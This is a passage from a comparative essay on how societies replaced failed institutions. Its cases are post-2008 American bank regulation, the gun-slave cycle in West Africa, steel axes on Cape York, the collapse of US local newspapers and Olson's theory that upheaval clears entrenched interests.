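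In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 required yearly stress tests, in which the Federal Reserve calculates how much capital each large bank would lose in a severe recession. Since 2020 the result has set the size of the bank's capital buffer, which must be at least 2.5 per cent, according to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*. The act also gave regulators a way to close a huge financial firm without a bailout, and created a bureau to protect consumers. Large American banks' capital rose from about 5.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets at the start of 2009 to over 12 per cent by 2015.

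The first serious test came in March 2020, when the pandemic shut down much of the economy. The large banks stayed open and kept lending, which they could hardly have done with the capital they held in 2008. But the Federal Reserve bought around a trillion dollars of government bonds in a few weeks and rescued the money-market funds again, and Congress sent money to households and businesses. Borrowers who might have defaulted therefore kept paying. The banks' capital helped, but nobody can tell whether it would have been enough without that support.

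Three years later, Silicon Valley Bank failed in two days. It had put its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. About 94 per cent of its deposits were above the insurance limit of $250,000, so customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money. They withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023 and asked for another $100 billion the next morning. In 2008, customers of Washington Mutual had taken more than a week to withdraw about $17 billion. Phones and group chats sped up the run on Silicon Valley Bank, and so did its unusual clientele of start-ups that shared the same investors.

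Congress had loosened the rules before Silicon Valley Bank failed. A 2018 law raised the size at which a bank automatically faced the strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets, and Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion. In its April 2023 review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first, but also slow supervisors and the weaker rules. Stricter stress tests might not have caught the problem, because the scenarios used at the time had interest rates falling. In Europe, Credit Suisse comfortably met its Basel III capital requirements, which protect a bank from losses, but frightened customers still withdrew their money and it had to sell itself to a rival in March 2023.

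To stop the panic from spreading, the American government guaranteed all deposits, including uninsured ones, at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which failed two days later. This worked, and other banks paid for the guarantee through a special charge. But it also led large depositors to expect a rescue, the danger Roosevelt saw in deposit insurance.

### What regulators had loosened by late 2026

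In July 2023, American regulators proposed raising large banks' capital requirements by about 16 per cent to complete the Basel III reforms. Banks campaigned against the plan, and in March 2026 the three main regulators replaced it with new proposals. R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) welcomed the change. Dropping the 2023 plan left the gaps it was meant to close, though this did not weaken any existing rule because the plan had never taken effect.

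The Federal Reserve has also changed its stress tests. On 30 September 2026 it voted 6–1 to average each bank's results over two years and to ask for public comment on its models and scenarios every year (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). If a bank's results imply a capital buffer of 3 per cent one year and 5 per cent the next, it will need 4 per cent in the second year. Averaging need not lower capital over time, because it also slows reductions, but it delays the increase when a bank becomes riskier.

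Opening the models to comment is better justified, because a bank can hardly challenge a capital requirement if it cannot see how officials calculated it. But a bank that knows the test in advance can arrange its business to pass.

The existing protections remain substantial. In the June 2026 stress test, large banks' capital fell by only 1.6 percentage points despite $708 billion in hypothetical losses, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). This was the smallest fall since 2020, according to Campbell's (2026) *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*. The smaller fall may reflect stronger banks or an easier test. The result did not affect capital requirements because the Federal Reserve (2026) had already decided to keep buffers unchanged until 2027.

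Elections may help explain why such rules loosen. Karsten Müller's study of 58 countries between 2000 and 2014 found that around elections, especially close ones, governments tended to relax rules protecting the financial system. *Electoral Cycles in Macroprudential Regulation* (Gáspár, Sandström and colleagues, 2025) reproduced those results from the original data.

### The five questions

| | United States, 1907–1934 | Germany after 1931 | United States after 2008 |
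|---|---|---|---|
| Is the old job done? | Not by the Federal Reserve in 1930–1933. Yes once deposit insurance began. | Yes for banking. Parliamentary government collapsed. | Mostly. Large banks held up in 2020, but three sizeable ones failed in 2023. |
| For how many people? | Savers at insured banks, up to $2,500 each at first. | Most bank customers, though the Nazi state later robbed Jewish ones. | Depositors up to $250,000, and in 2023 some far above it. |
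| Who can hold the successor to account? | Congress, which rewrote the rules after the Federal Reserve failed. | Voters until 1933, then nobody outside the regime. | Congress and the courts, though few voters follow capital rules and banks follow them closely. |
| How long was the gap? | 7 years from the panic of 1907 to the Federal Reserve, or 7 months to the stopgap. About 3 years from the first panic of 1930 to deposit insurance. | About a year for the largest banks. 16 years from 1933 to a new democracy in the west, and 57 in the east. | Under 2 years to the Dodd-Frank Act, and several more before the capital rules took full effect. |
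| What was lost during it? | Savings in thousands of failed banks, and millions of jobs. | Jobs and savings, then democracy and millions of lives, with the banking crisis as one cause among several. | About 8.7 million jobs, and the homes of many people who could not pay their mortgages. |

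## Guns in West Africa and steel axes in Aboriginal Australia

The German, English and American institutions that broke down were eventually replaced by others that served at least some of the same people. In eighteenth-century West Africa, most of the communities that slave raiders attacked never got replacement institutions. On Australia's Cape York Peninsula, a church mission and then a government department took over much of what Aboriginal people had run for themselves. Including these cases helps correct for survivorship bias, because the people who lost most left few written records.

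### How guns and slave raiding fed each other

West Africans relied on alliances, local courts and customary limits on war for protection from attack and kidnapping. This protection was never complete, since slavery had long existed in the region. Nunn (2011), in *Empirical Evidence on the Long-Term Impacts of Africa's Slave Trades*, estimates that traders took about 700,000 people across the Sahara between 1400 and 1599. The Atlantic trade started smaller but grew from about 600,000 captives in the seventeenth century to 8.3 million in the eighteenth.

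Few European guns reached West Africa before the late seventeenth century, as Whatley explains in *The gun-slave hypothesis and the 18th century British slave trade* (2018). The Catholic Church forbade sales to non-Christians, and the old matchlock musket worked badly in the tropics. Protestant traders ignored the ban, and from the 1680s they could sell the more reliable flintlock. The historians David Eltis and Lawrence Jennings estimate that shipments rose from 20,000 guns a year in the 1680s to 200,000 in the 1780s.

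The economists Henry Gemery and Jan Hogendorn described what followed as an arms race in which communities had to "raid or be raided". Suppose two neighbouring towns have no guns, so neither can easily attack the other. A trader offers two muskets for each captive. The first town raids some nearby villages, sells 50 people and arms 100 men. The second town is now in danger, and if it has no gold or ivory to sell, it can get muskets only by selling captives too. Once it has also sold 50 people, the towns are as evenly matched as before, but 100 people have been sold and both towns need more gunpowder.

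In 1730 a Dutch official on the Gold Coast, in what is now Ghana, wrote that imported guns had caused terrible wars, and that the hope of easy profit made people forget their other work and revive old disputes. Communities that wanted to stay out of the wars and the slave trade could build walls, move to rugged country or pay a stronger neighbour for protection. Some had to hand over slaves as payment, which drew them into the trade anyway.

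### Whatley's test

Many historians think this story is too simple. John Thornton argues that African rulers bought guns because they were building larger armies for their own reasons, and that captives were a by-product of political wars. Osei Bonsu, king of the Asante empire, told a British envoy around 1820, "I cannot make war to catch slaves in the Bush, like a thief." But Britain had banned its slave trade by then, so the king had reason to play down his part in it.

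Whatley tested the idea with yearly figures from 1699 to 1807 for British gunpowder shipped to Africa, the other goods on board, and the captives British ships took away. He used gunpowder because British customs kept no separate count of guns, and because powder spoils quickly in damp heat, so each year's shipment is a fair guide to how much people could fire. Powder and captives rose together over the century, but many unrelated things did too, so he looked at the timing. After a year with unusually large powder shipments, the number of captives tended to rise. That rise then brought in more powder for another two or three years.

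British demand for slaves might still have driven both gunpowder shipments and slave exports. To deal with this, Whatley used Britain's wars in Europe. Powder makers expanded in wartime, and peace left them with spare capacity and a product that was costly to store, so they could supply Africa cheaply for reasons unrelated to African politics. By this method, 10 per cent more powder led to about 1.9 per cent more captives the next year. A simpler calculation gives an increase in captives of about 4 per cent over five years. Whatley writes in his summary that 1 per cent more gunpowder raised slave exports by 50 per cent, but his tables imply 0.4 to 0.5 per cent.

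Peace also made the Atlantic safer for slave ships, which could have increased the number of captives regardless of the gunpowder supply. Whatley partly allows for this by including the value of all goods shipped. When he repeated the timing analysis with 17 other goods in place of gunpowder, four of them also predicted more captives. One was wrought iron, which may have included guns, but the others included glass and textiles, which are harder to explain. The result for gunpowder itself is only borderline statistically significant. The study makes a gun-slave cycle more likely but doesn't show that guns were the main reason the slave trade grew.

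The British figures are most informative about places where British traders dominated, such as the coast of what is now south-eastern Nigeria. Armed merchants called the Aro pushed into the densely populated Igbo country there from about 1740, and slave exports rose sharply. The Aro also controlled an oracle that settled disputes over a wide area. People could still bring disputes to it, but the Aro now profited from convictions by selling many of the people it condemned.

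### Asante and Dahomey

The best-known new states of the period formed elsewhere. Asante began partly as a defensive alliance of several Akan clans against Denkyira, a stronger neighbour that sold gold and captives for guns. The clans secured their own supply of firearms, cut off Denkyira's, and won their independence in 1701. By 1750 Asante claimed most of what is now Ghana. Further east, Dahomey had a large standing army with muskets, and by 1730 it had conquered the coastal kingdoms through which slaves and guns passed.

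The new Asante state protected the free people at its centre, judged their disputes and kept the roads open, so for them it was a real successor to the old arrangements. For the peoples it conquered in the north, it was closer to the danger those arrangements had guarded against, because it stopped guns from reaching them and took slaves from them as tribute. Even Dahomey paid tribute for decades to Oyo, a neighbouring empire with powerful cavalry.

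Whatley suggests that many captives came from skirmishes and kidnappings among small communities without a central ruler, and most may not have come from great wars. European visitors to the royal courts of Asante and Dahomey wrote down what the kings said, but hardly anyone recorded the views of people whose villages raiders had emptied.

### Incomes and trust today

In *The Long-Term Effects of Africa's Slave Trades*, Nunn (2008) tried to measure the lasting damage. He combined shipping records with documents listing captives' ethnic origins to estimate how many people each of 52 African countries lost to the trades. The countries that lost the most people for their size are generally the poorest today.

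Nunn found that the slave trade drew heavily on densely populated and relatively prosperous areas, so earlier poverty is unlikely to explain why the countries that lost more people are poorer now. He also compared countries by their distance from the places that bought slaves, such as the American plantations. Countries nearer to the buyers lost more people for reasons unrelated to their own economies, and they are poorer too. In a later review, *Understanding the Long-Run Effects of Africa's Slave Trades*, Nunn (2017) estimated that the trade accounts for 72 per cent of the income gap between Africa and the rest of the world.

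That figure rests on only 52 countries, many of which resemble their neighbours. The historian Gareth Austin objects that such studies skip from the slave trades to the present, passing over colonial rule and independence. The economists Margherita Bottero and Björn Wallace strengthened this objection in 2013 by applying Nunn's comparison to earlier incomes. They found almost no link between slave exports and income in 1960, and a clear one only from 1970. The slave trades may have left weak states whose faults mattered most after independence, but something else could have held these countries back after 1960. The evidence that the trades did lasting harm is much stronger than the evidence for any estimate of how much.

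Nunn and Wantchekon (2011), in *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, examined how the slave trade may have created mistrust that persists today. Early in the trade, captives came mainly from wars and raids by states. Later, people kidnapped and tricked their neighbours, and some sold friends and relatives. Suspicion was a sensible response, and parents may have taught it to their children.

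Nunn and Wantchekon matched survey answers from about 20,000 people in 17 countries with the number of captives taken from each person's ethnic group. People from harder-hit groups trusted relatives, neighbours and local government less. The differences were modest, usually well under one step on a four-step scale. To test whether the slave trade was the cause, they used the distance from the coast to where each person's ancestors had lived, while allowing for where the person lived now. Ancestors near the coast were also more exposed to missionaries and colonial officials, which could have affected trust too. The researchers allowed for several such influences and found no similar pattern in parts of the world without the trade.

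They also compared people who had moved away from their ancestors' land. Most of the effect persisted after people moved, which suggests that families passed on the distrust. If it came only from bad local government, most of it should have faded once people left. A society in which fewer people trust their neighbours will find it harder to build new institutions, so the trade may have delayed the replacement of those it wrecked.

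### The steel axe on Cape York

The Yir Yoront are an Aboriginal people from the western coast of Cape York Peninsula in Queensland. The anthropologist Lauriston Sharp worked with them and neighbouring groups for 29 months between 1933 and 1935. In a 1952 article, *Steel Axes for Stone-Age Australians*, he argued that steel axes from missionaries were destroying their society.

He first described the social role of stone axes. The coast had no suitable stone, so axe heads came from quarries about 400 miles to the south through a long line of trading partners. Yir Yoront men traded spears tipped with stingray barbs for them, often at the large gatherings where boys went through initiation. Only adult men made and owned axes. Women used them every day to collect firewood but had to borrow them from a husband or male relative, which reminded everybody of the men's authority over them.

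Missionaries gave steel axes to people they thought deserving, including women and young men. Older men, who distrusted the mission, sometimes had to borrow axes from their wives or from boys. Men needed trading partners less, and the gatherings lost some of their importance.

Sharp thought the damage to belief was worse. Every object was supposed to belong to a clan, whose mythical ancestors had brought it into the world. The stone axe had such a story, but people couldn't agree which clan owned the steel one. Sharp wrote that the steel axe was "hacking at the supports of the entire cultural system", and predicted that people would abandon their traditional beliefs altogether. Missionaries could then offer them a new religion.

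### What Taylor found later

To check Sharp's account, the anthropologist John Taylor studied Edward River from 1968. Some of the Yir Yoront had moved to this mission settlement, founded in 1938, along with other groups Sharp had studied. Taylor's *Goods and Gods* reports that adults and children could still name their clans' main totems (the animals, objects and events that linked each clan to its myths and land). It also reports that men still owned the axes and women still borrowed them.

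People had adapted their stories to include the newcomers. In one old myth, two brothers set fire to a crowded shelter. By Taylor's time, it had a few extra lines in which the first people to jump out, unburnt, became white people. Residents had once abandoned their huts after a death, but government houses were too expensive to abandon, so they invented a ceremony to reopen them.

Taylor thinks Sharp went wrong because he had recorded more than 220 totems for a single clan of about 40 people. If all 26 clans had as many, their myths would have covered practically everything and left no place for anything new. But the residents did not expect their myths to explain everything. They assumed white people had stories for white people's things. Taylor believes the anxiety Sharp saw was a short-lived worry about getting a regular supply of European goods, which people resolved by inviting the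 Anglicans to set up a mission.

Taylor's follow-up is good evidence against Sharp's claim that belief collapsed, but weaker evidence about the rest of Sharp's account, because many Yir Yoront lived at another settlement 65 kilometres away and Taylor says little about the old trading partnerships. Some important customs did end. Edward River held its last initiation ceremony in 1946, and people stopped performing rituals to increase the supply of wild food once they could buy most of their food at the store. By 1988 the settlement suffered from widespread alcohol abuse, violence and neglect of children and old people, and Taylor says tradition had no remedy for these problems.

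Axes were a small part of what Europeans brought. In 1864 armed drovers killed at least 30 Aboriginal people near the Mitchell River. Settlers took large areas of nearby land for cattle in the 1880s. A Queensland law of 1897 gave officials wide powers over where Aboriginal people lived and worked. At Edward River, missionaries stopped people from settling serious grievances by fighting, and banned the old way of mourning over an exposed body. The state government took control in 1967. Taylor (1984), in *Of acts and axes*, found that the government's plan to turn Edward River into an ordinary country town was failing too, and that the community still depended on outside managers.

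### Technology, conquest and outside demand

Europeans did not conquer most of the West African interior until the late nineteenth century, so conquest cannot explain the raids of the eighteenth. The effect of guns is harder to separate from the effect of demand for slaves. *The Gun-Slave Cycle in the 18th Century British Slave Trade*, an earlier version of Whatley's research, found little evidence that exports responded to the price of slaves, and some evidence that British credit helped to pay for the expansion. These findings give weapons and loans a larger role than changes in price. But raiders could exchange captives for powder only because American planters wanted slaves, and people had already run a large slave trade across the Sahara without European muskets. Guns probably made an existing trade more violent and much larger.

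Settlers had taken land on Cape York and the state had taken power, though nobody there was buying captives. Most of the harm from steel axes came from missionaries giving them directly to women and young men, bypassing the older men who had controlled the supply. Men at Edward River later owned the axes again, and the axes were still steel, so the technology did not dictate who had authority. Land and self-government were much harder to recover than control of the axes.

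### The five questions

| | Asante and Dahomey | Communities they and others raided | Edward River |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the old job done? | Yes, for many of their own free people. | Mostly not. Walls and flight gave some protection. | In part. Beliefs and mourning customs adapted, but the settlement struggled to keep people safe. |
| For how many people? | Unknown, and fewer than the states ruled. | Few, though nobody counted. | About 280 residents in 1968. |
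| Who can hold the successor to account? | Leading chiefs in Asante, and very few people in Dahomey. | Nobody in the raided communities. | The Anglican Church, then the Queensland government. Residents had little power. |
| How long was the gap? | About 20 years from the first flintlocks to Asante's independence, and 50 to Dahomey's dominance. | About 200 years, until colonial governments replaced the raiding states without giving these communities much say. | The mission opened within a few years of Sharp's visit, but outsiders still ran the settlement in the 1970s. |
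| What was lost during it? | Lives in wars of expansion, and some of their own people to slavery. | Most of the 8.3 million people taken across the Atlantic in the eighteenth century, and perhaps trust among those left behind. | Lives and land to settlers, initiation ceremonies, and control over their own affairs. |

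## Local newspapers after the internet

Local newspapers in the United States are still collapsing. More than 3,500 papers have closed or merged since 2005, and the industry has lost three quarters of its jobs. New outlets do some of the same work, occasionally better, but they employ far fewer reporters and mostly serve cities.

### How classified ads paid for reporters

Few people would pay for a story about a zoning meeting on its own, but newspapers could afford to report it because they also sold advertising. People selling a car or letting a flat needed to reach the whole town, and usually only the local paper could do that. In 2000 American newspapers earned $49 billion from advertising and $11 billion from readers, according to *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers* (Djourelova, Durante and Martin, 2021). Classified ads brought in 40 per cent of the advertising revenue,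 or nearly $20 billion.

People who never read the paper benefited too, because councils had a reason to behave well when they expected a reporter at their meetings. But the arrangement depended on advertisers having no alternative to the local paper. That lack of competition helped many publishers earn profit margins above 20 per cent in the 1990s.

Craigslist, which Craig Newmark started in San Francisco in 1995, let people post classified ads online, mostly for free. It covered 115 places by 2005 and 331 by 2008. Newspapers' advertising revenue fell to $26 billion in 2010, although a deep recession and other online advertising also contributed.

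### What Craigslist did to newsrooms and voters

Craigslist reached some places years before others, which created a natural experiment. Djourelova and colleagues followed over 1,500 daily papers from 1995 to 2010, comparing those in counties with and without a Craigslist site. Craigslist tended to open first in large places with good internet connections. After adjusting for both factors, they found no link between its arrival date and the local paper's circulation or staff numbers. Craigslist carried no news, so the comparison separates the loss of classified ads from the other ways the internet hurt newspapers.

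After Craigslist arrived, the average paper cut about 1.2 jobs, or 6 per cent of those listed in an industry yearbook. Papers that had employed a manager for classified ads, a sign that they relied on such ads, cut 14 per cent. Editors who handled politics were especially likely to lose their jobs, while those who handled sports and entertainment were largely unaffected. Affected papers mentioned their local members of Congress about 30 per cent less often, but wrote about national party leaders as much as before.

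Circulation also fell. The people who stopped reading were those likely to be interested in the news pages, which suggests that thinner coverage drove them away, not just the loss of the ads. They did not switch to online news, national papers, radio or television.

Voters became less likely to choose different parties for president and Congress, and ideologically extreme candidates did better. People who know little about a local candidate presumably rely more on the party label. *Newspaper closures polarize voting behavior* (Darr, Hitt and Dunaway, 2018) found a similar but small effect, with split-ticket voting down by 1.9 per cent where a paper had closed.

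This is strong evidence that losing ad revenue reduced political reporting, but Craigslist explains only a small part of the collapse. A 6 per cent cut is far smaller than the later loss of three quarters of all newspaper jobs, and Craigslist had no clear effect on the number of papers. The study counted mentions of members of Congress, so it cannot show how many council meetings or trials went unreported.

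### What happens after a paper closes

Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020) found in *Financing dies in darkness* that local governments' borrowing costs rose by 5 to 11 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) after a newspaper closed, or about $650,000 per bond issue. A county that borrows $65 million for ten years at an extra 10 basis points pays $65,000 more each year, or $650,000 in total. Government wages and deficits also rose after closures, and officials more often sold bonds through a bank they had chosen instead of asking banks to bid.

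Borrowing costs did not rise in neighbouring areas that still had good news coverage, which makes it less likely that a declining local economy both ruined the newspapers and worried lenders. According to a Brookings summary (2018), newspapers mattered most in states with poor-quality government.

*Local News Shortage Leads to $1.1 Billion in Extra Borrowing Costs*, from the advocacy group Rebuild Local News, reaches its total by applying this result to everyone who lives in a *news desert*, an area with little or no local news. That total is much less reliable than the original finding, because Gao and colleagues measured what happened when a place lost its paper, and just over 150 counties already lacked a local news source in 2005.

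Researchers disagree about the effect on turnout. Djourelova and colleagues found none in presidential or House elections. *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson, 2011) found that an additional daily paper raised turnout by about 0.3 percentage points, with most of the effect coming from a place's first paper. The main estimate covers 1869 to 1928, when voters had few other sources of news, but the effect on turnout in congressional elections looked similar in recent decades.

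The closure of the Cincinnati Post at the end of 2007 is a useful test because a contract had fixed the date thirty years earlier, so a sudden local slump could not have caused it. In *Do Newspapers Matter?* (2013), Schulhofer-Wohl and Garrido found that in the Kentucky suburbs that had relied on the Post, fewer people then ran for local office, incumbents won more often, and turnout fell. The estimates are imprecise because they come from a few suburbs and one small paper.

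These findings may all be right. Craigslist mostly shrank papers without closing them, so residents still had a local paper to read. Djourelova and colleagues also did not study council elections, where voters have few other sources of information.

Corruption is harder to measure. Matherly and Greenwood found in *No News Is Bad News* that federal corruption charges rose by about 7 per cent in districts where a major daily closed. Charges depend on what prosecutors discover and choose to pursue, as well as on how many officials take bribes. But reporters often uncover such cases, so one might have expected charges to fall after a closure.

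The best evidence that coverage makes politicians work harder comes from Snyder and Strömberg's *Press Coverage and Political Accountability* (2010). Newspapers write less about a member of Congress when few of their readers live in that member's district. Where district boundaries matched newspaper markets poorly, voters knew less about their representatives, who testified at fewer hearings and won less federal money for their districts.

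### Closures in 2025 and 2026

According to *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026), from the Local News Initiative at Northwestern University's Medill journalism school, 170 US newspapers closed between July 2025 and August 2026, and the number of counties with no local news source rose by 26 to 238. That was the largest one-year rise in at least five years. About 5,400 papers remain, down from nearly 9,000 two decades ago.

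Many of the papers that closed recently were small independents, which faced falling advertising and an 18 per cent rise in the price of newsprint. In southern Illinois, closures left a 130-mile stretch of five counties with essentially no local journalism. The nearest regional paper, the Southern Illinoisan, has three news reporters to cover an area larger than Massachusetts.

Surviving papers have fewer staff and readers. *The State of Local News 2025* (Metzger, 2025) reports that newspaper employment, including printers and sales staff as well as journalists, fell from 365,460 in 2005 to 91,550 in 2024. Circulation fell from about 120 million to 38 million. Online readers have not made up the difference, since traffic to local papers' websites has recently halved, according to Editor and Publisher's *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026). One likely reason is that search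 engines now answer many questions with AI summaries.

### The successors

Digital newsrooms are the most promising replacement. Metzger counts 695 independent local news sites, 44 per cent of them non-profit, and another 853 that belong to networks. Mississippi Today, a non-profit site, won a Pulitzer Prize in 2023 for reporting on the misuse of state welfare money, and Lookout Santa Cruz won one four years after it opened.

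But these newsrooms are too few, and most are far from the places with the greatest need. Over 90 per cent of digital-only sites are in metropolitan counties, while almost 80 per cent of news deserts are mainly rural. Urban areas also receive 98 per cent of the money donated through large journalism grants. Medill found 75 new local outlets in the latest year, fewer than half the number of papers that closed over a slightly longer period.

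Between 2008 and 2020, online-only publishers added about a quarter as many newsroom jobs as newspapers lost. Newspaper newsrooms shrank from about 71,000 people to 31,000, while newsrooms at online-only publishers grew from 7,400 to 18,000, according to the Pew Research Center. Many of the new jobs were in national news. Online publishers then cut more than 1,800 journalist jobs between 2023 and 2024, more than newspapers did, according to Metzger.

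Newsletters are cheap to produce, so they can multiply without adding much reporting. Patch grew from under 2,000 local sites to more than 11,000 in a year, but only 535 published original local reporting. Almost all the others were newsletters that collected news from elsewhere. A journalist who leaves a paper to write a newsletter may do more original reporting, but one person can rarely cover the council, the courts and the schools.

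Other sites imitate local papers. The Des Moines Sun and the Ann Arbor Times sound like old family papers but belong to Metric Media, a network with conservative backers. Groups aligned with Democrats run similar sites. In June 2024 NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, counted 1,265 partisan sites posing as local news, slightly more than the 1,213 daily newspapers in Medill's 2023 report. But a study of Americans' web browsing found that only about 4 per cent of adults visited one of these sites before the 2020 election.

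AI lets publishers fill a site with even fewer staff. McClatchy, which owns 29 daily papers, laid off more than 90 journalists in September 2026. *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* (Keierleber, 2026) describes the plan the company has since presented to staff, which is built around AI and includes four new websites with AI-generated articles. An unnamed person close to the executives told the New York Times that AI was not the reason for the layoffs, and the company was already in trouble, with 39 per cent fewer online visitors than a year earlier. The new sites cover true crime, camping, college sports and life on the southern coast. They may earn money, but sites on those subjects will not replace a reporter who covers city hall.

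Television and public radio newsrooms could fill some of the gap. But TV owners are merging stations and cutting staff. Local News Initiative's *Consolidation City* (2026) describes this in Indianapolis, which used to have four competing TV newsrooms. Public radio signals reach 82 per cent of news deserts, but in July 2025 Congress cancelled more than $1 billion in funding for public broadcasting. KOTZ, a station in Arctic Alaska with one reporter for a region larger than Indiana, had relied on federal money for about 40 per cent of its budget.

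### The case for optimism

Free listings benefited the public. Seamans and Zhu, in *Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets* (2014), estimate that Craigslist saved classified-ad buyers $5 billion between 2000 and 2007. Tenants, job-seekers and people selling furniture had been paying for the newsroom through high ad prices, whether or not they wanted the news.

Readers also have more choice. Someone in a small town can read national papers, watch a council meeting online, or follow a neighbour who writes about the schools. Some of these newer sources cover communities that the old paper ignored. National investigative reporting also has new backers. ProPublica, a non-profit that began publishing in 2008, has a large investigative staff and pays reporters at local newsrooms to work on long projects.

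These benefits do not replace routine local reporting. A video of a council meeting helps only if somebody watches it and knows what the council left out, and a national newsroom can investigate only a few towns a year. Djourelova and colleagues also found no sign that people who stopped reading their weakened local paper read more news online.

The optimists' best argument is that the successors to local newspapers are young. Most local Craigslist sites opened less than 25 years ago, while English industrial towns waited 55 years for a law that required clean water and sewers. Donors and governments may yet find ways to fund reporting that advertisers no longer support. Illinois has given more than $4 million in tax credits, which supported over 260 journalism jobs at 120 outlets, according to Rebuild Local News. More than half of those outlets were outside the Chicago area, so the money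 reached places that donors often miss.

Even so, Illinois lost 30 papers between July 2025 and August 2026, twice as many as any other state. It might have lost more without the credits, but they were not enough to stop the losses. In October 2026 a new non-profit, Southern Illinois Source, began covering the region's news deserts with students, freelancers and a $100,000 grant, which would pay one or two experienced reporters for a year.

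### The five questions

| Question | Answer in late 2026 | Can anyone settle it yet? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the old job done? | In part. Many cities still have several newsrooms, but 238 counties have no local news source. | Only for those counties. Elsewhere, the number of outlets does not show how many councils and courts a reporter still visits. |
| For how many people? | In 2025 about 50 million Americans lived in counties with one local news source or none. | Roughly, though some of the other counties have only weak coverage. |
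| Who can hold the successor to account? | Subscribers and donors can withdraw support from a non-profit. Readers of partisan sites often do not know who owns them. | Not fully, because owners and funding are still changing. |
| How long was the gap? | 21 years since 2005, and still growing in rural areas. | No. No successor yet covers most of the places that lost their papers. |
| What was lost during it? | About 3,500 papers by 2025, over 270,000 jobs, much coverage of local politicians, and some public money through higher borrowing costs. | No. The losses continue, and nobody can count the scandals that went unreported. |

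## Why some breakdowns led to better institutions and others did not

Few of the successors did well on all five questions, and the quickest replacements were not always the best.

| Case | Is the old job done? | For how many people? | Who can hold the successor to account? | How long was the gap? | What was lost during it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German cities after 1517 | Yes | Residents of 103 cities | Citizens and auditors | Up to 28 years for most | Some schooling and relief |
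| Lands of Protestant princes | In part | Unknown | Hardly anyone below the prince | No clear end by 1600 | Church wealth that could have paid for schools |
| English poor relief after 1540 | Yes | The poor of every parish | Magistrates | 58 years | Alms, schools and hospitals |
| Control of books after 1521 | In part | Mainly readers in towns | Censors, later buyers and courts | 23 years to the Catholic Index, 144 to a scientific journal | Lives in witch trials and wars, only partly because of printing |
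| Work rules and relief in industrial England | Yes, by 1911 | Textile workers first, then most manual workers | Parliament, union members and voters | 19 years to inspectors, 61 to secure unions | Weavers' pay and many children's health |
| Water and sewers in English towns | Yes, and better than before | Most people in large towns by the 1880s | Local voters and Parliament | 55 years | Many lives, mainly young children's |
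| American banks, 1930–1934 | Yes | Insured savers | Congress | About 3 years | Savings and millions of jobs |
| Germany after 1931 | Banking yes, parliament no | Most bank customers | Nobody outside the regime after 1933 | 1 year for the banks, 16 for democracy in the west | Democracy and millions of lives |
| American banks after 2008 | Mostly | Depositors up to $250,000 | Congress and the courts | Under 2 years to a new law | 8.7 million jobs |
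| Asante and Dahomey | Yes, for many of their own free people | Unknown | Chiefs, or very few people | 20 to 50 years | Lives in wars of expansion |
| Communities that slave raiders attacked | Mostly not | Few | Nobody | About 200 years | Millions of people |
| Edward River | In part | About 280 | Church, then state officials | Still open in the 1970s | Land, lives and self-government |
| American local news | In part | Mostly people in cities | Subscribers, donors and owners | 21 years so far | Reporters, and coverage of local politics |

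In every case, people still needed what the old institution had done for them after it failed. Somebody usually had to build the replacement deliberately, often by passing a law. The main exceptions are the English newspapers that multiplied after licensing lapsed in 1695 and the Royal Society's journal, which its secretary started as a private venture. The people who lost most seldom gained from what came later, because they were dead, too old or living in the wrong place.

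Speed and quality did not go together. The slow English waterworks succeeded, while Germany's quick bank rescue did not save its democracy.

The thirteen rows cannot support a success rate, because they are not a fair sample of breakdowns. The count also depends on how one divides the cases. The German cities fill one row, but they could fill 239, one for each city, and 103 of those cities passed lasting laws. Sixteenth-century Germany would then outnumber all the other cases combined.

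### Olson's case for upheaval

The economist Mancur Olson gave the best-known argument that breakdown helps by clearing away entrenched interests. He made it in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982) and summarised it in Resources' *Why both the right and the left have failed*. It has five steps:

1. A lobby, union or cartel wins benefits for everyone in its trade, including people who contributed nothing. Each person therefore does better by leaving the work to others.
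2. Large groups overcome this problem only if they can reward people who join or punish people who don't. They also need able leaders and some luck, so organising can take a very long time.
3. Groups that do organise seldom disband, so a country that stays peaceful collects more and more of them.
4. Most groups are small compared with the whole country, and they gain from laws that make it poorer.
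5. Dictatorship or foreign occupation can destroy the groups, after which the economy grows quickly.

A trade that earns 1 per cent of national income might win a law that transfers $10 million to it and costs the country $100 million in lost output. The trade bears only $1 million of the loss, so it comes out $9 million ahead. An organisation that covered half the economy would bear $50 million, so it would have no reason to ask for the law. Olson calls such broad organisations "encompassing" and thinks they do much less damage.

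In a passage that Econlib quotes, he predicts that collapse will lead to fast growth only "after a free and stable legal order is established". Constant upheaval would not help, because it gives new groups openings to seek favours.

In *Explaining the Rain*, Heckelman (2007) reviewed more than 50 tests of Olson's theory and found that they generally supported it, though far from universally. Olson himself compared American states and found that those with a longer unbroken political history had more union members and slower growth. But older states also differed from younger ones in their industries, land and climate. Heckelman notes that only a handful of studies checked whether interest groups build up in stable societies. Most compared stability directly with growth, so they did not test that buildup, which is the part of the theory that matters most here.

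### Germany and Japan after 1945

Olson's main examples were West Germany and Japan, which grew fast after losing the Second World War, while Britain, which had not been invaded, grew slowly. West German output rose by nearly 8 per cent a year in the 1950s. Olson argued that Nazi rule and the Allied occupation had broken up the cartels and lobbies that used to hold the German economy back.

Eichengreen and Ritschl (2008), in *Understanding West German Economic Growth in the 1950s*, offer a simpler explanation. Output in the western zones collapsed at the end of the war, but most of the factories survived, and industrial capacity in 1948 was 13 per cent higher than in 1936. Allied bombers had cut the railways and power supplies, so factories could not get coal. Output for a given amount of labour and capital fell by 69 per cent between 1944 and 1946, compared with 12 per cent in Britain. An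 economy that has lost two thirds of its output can triple it by repairing the railways and reopening the mines, without better institutions.

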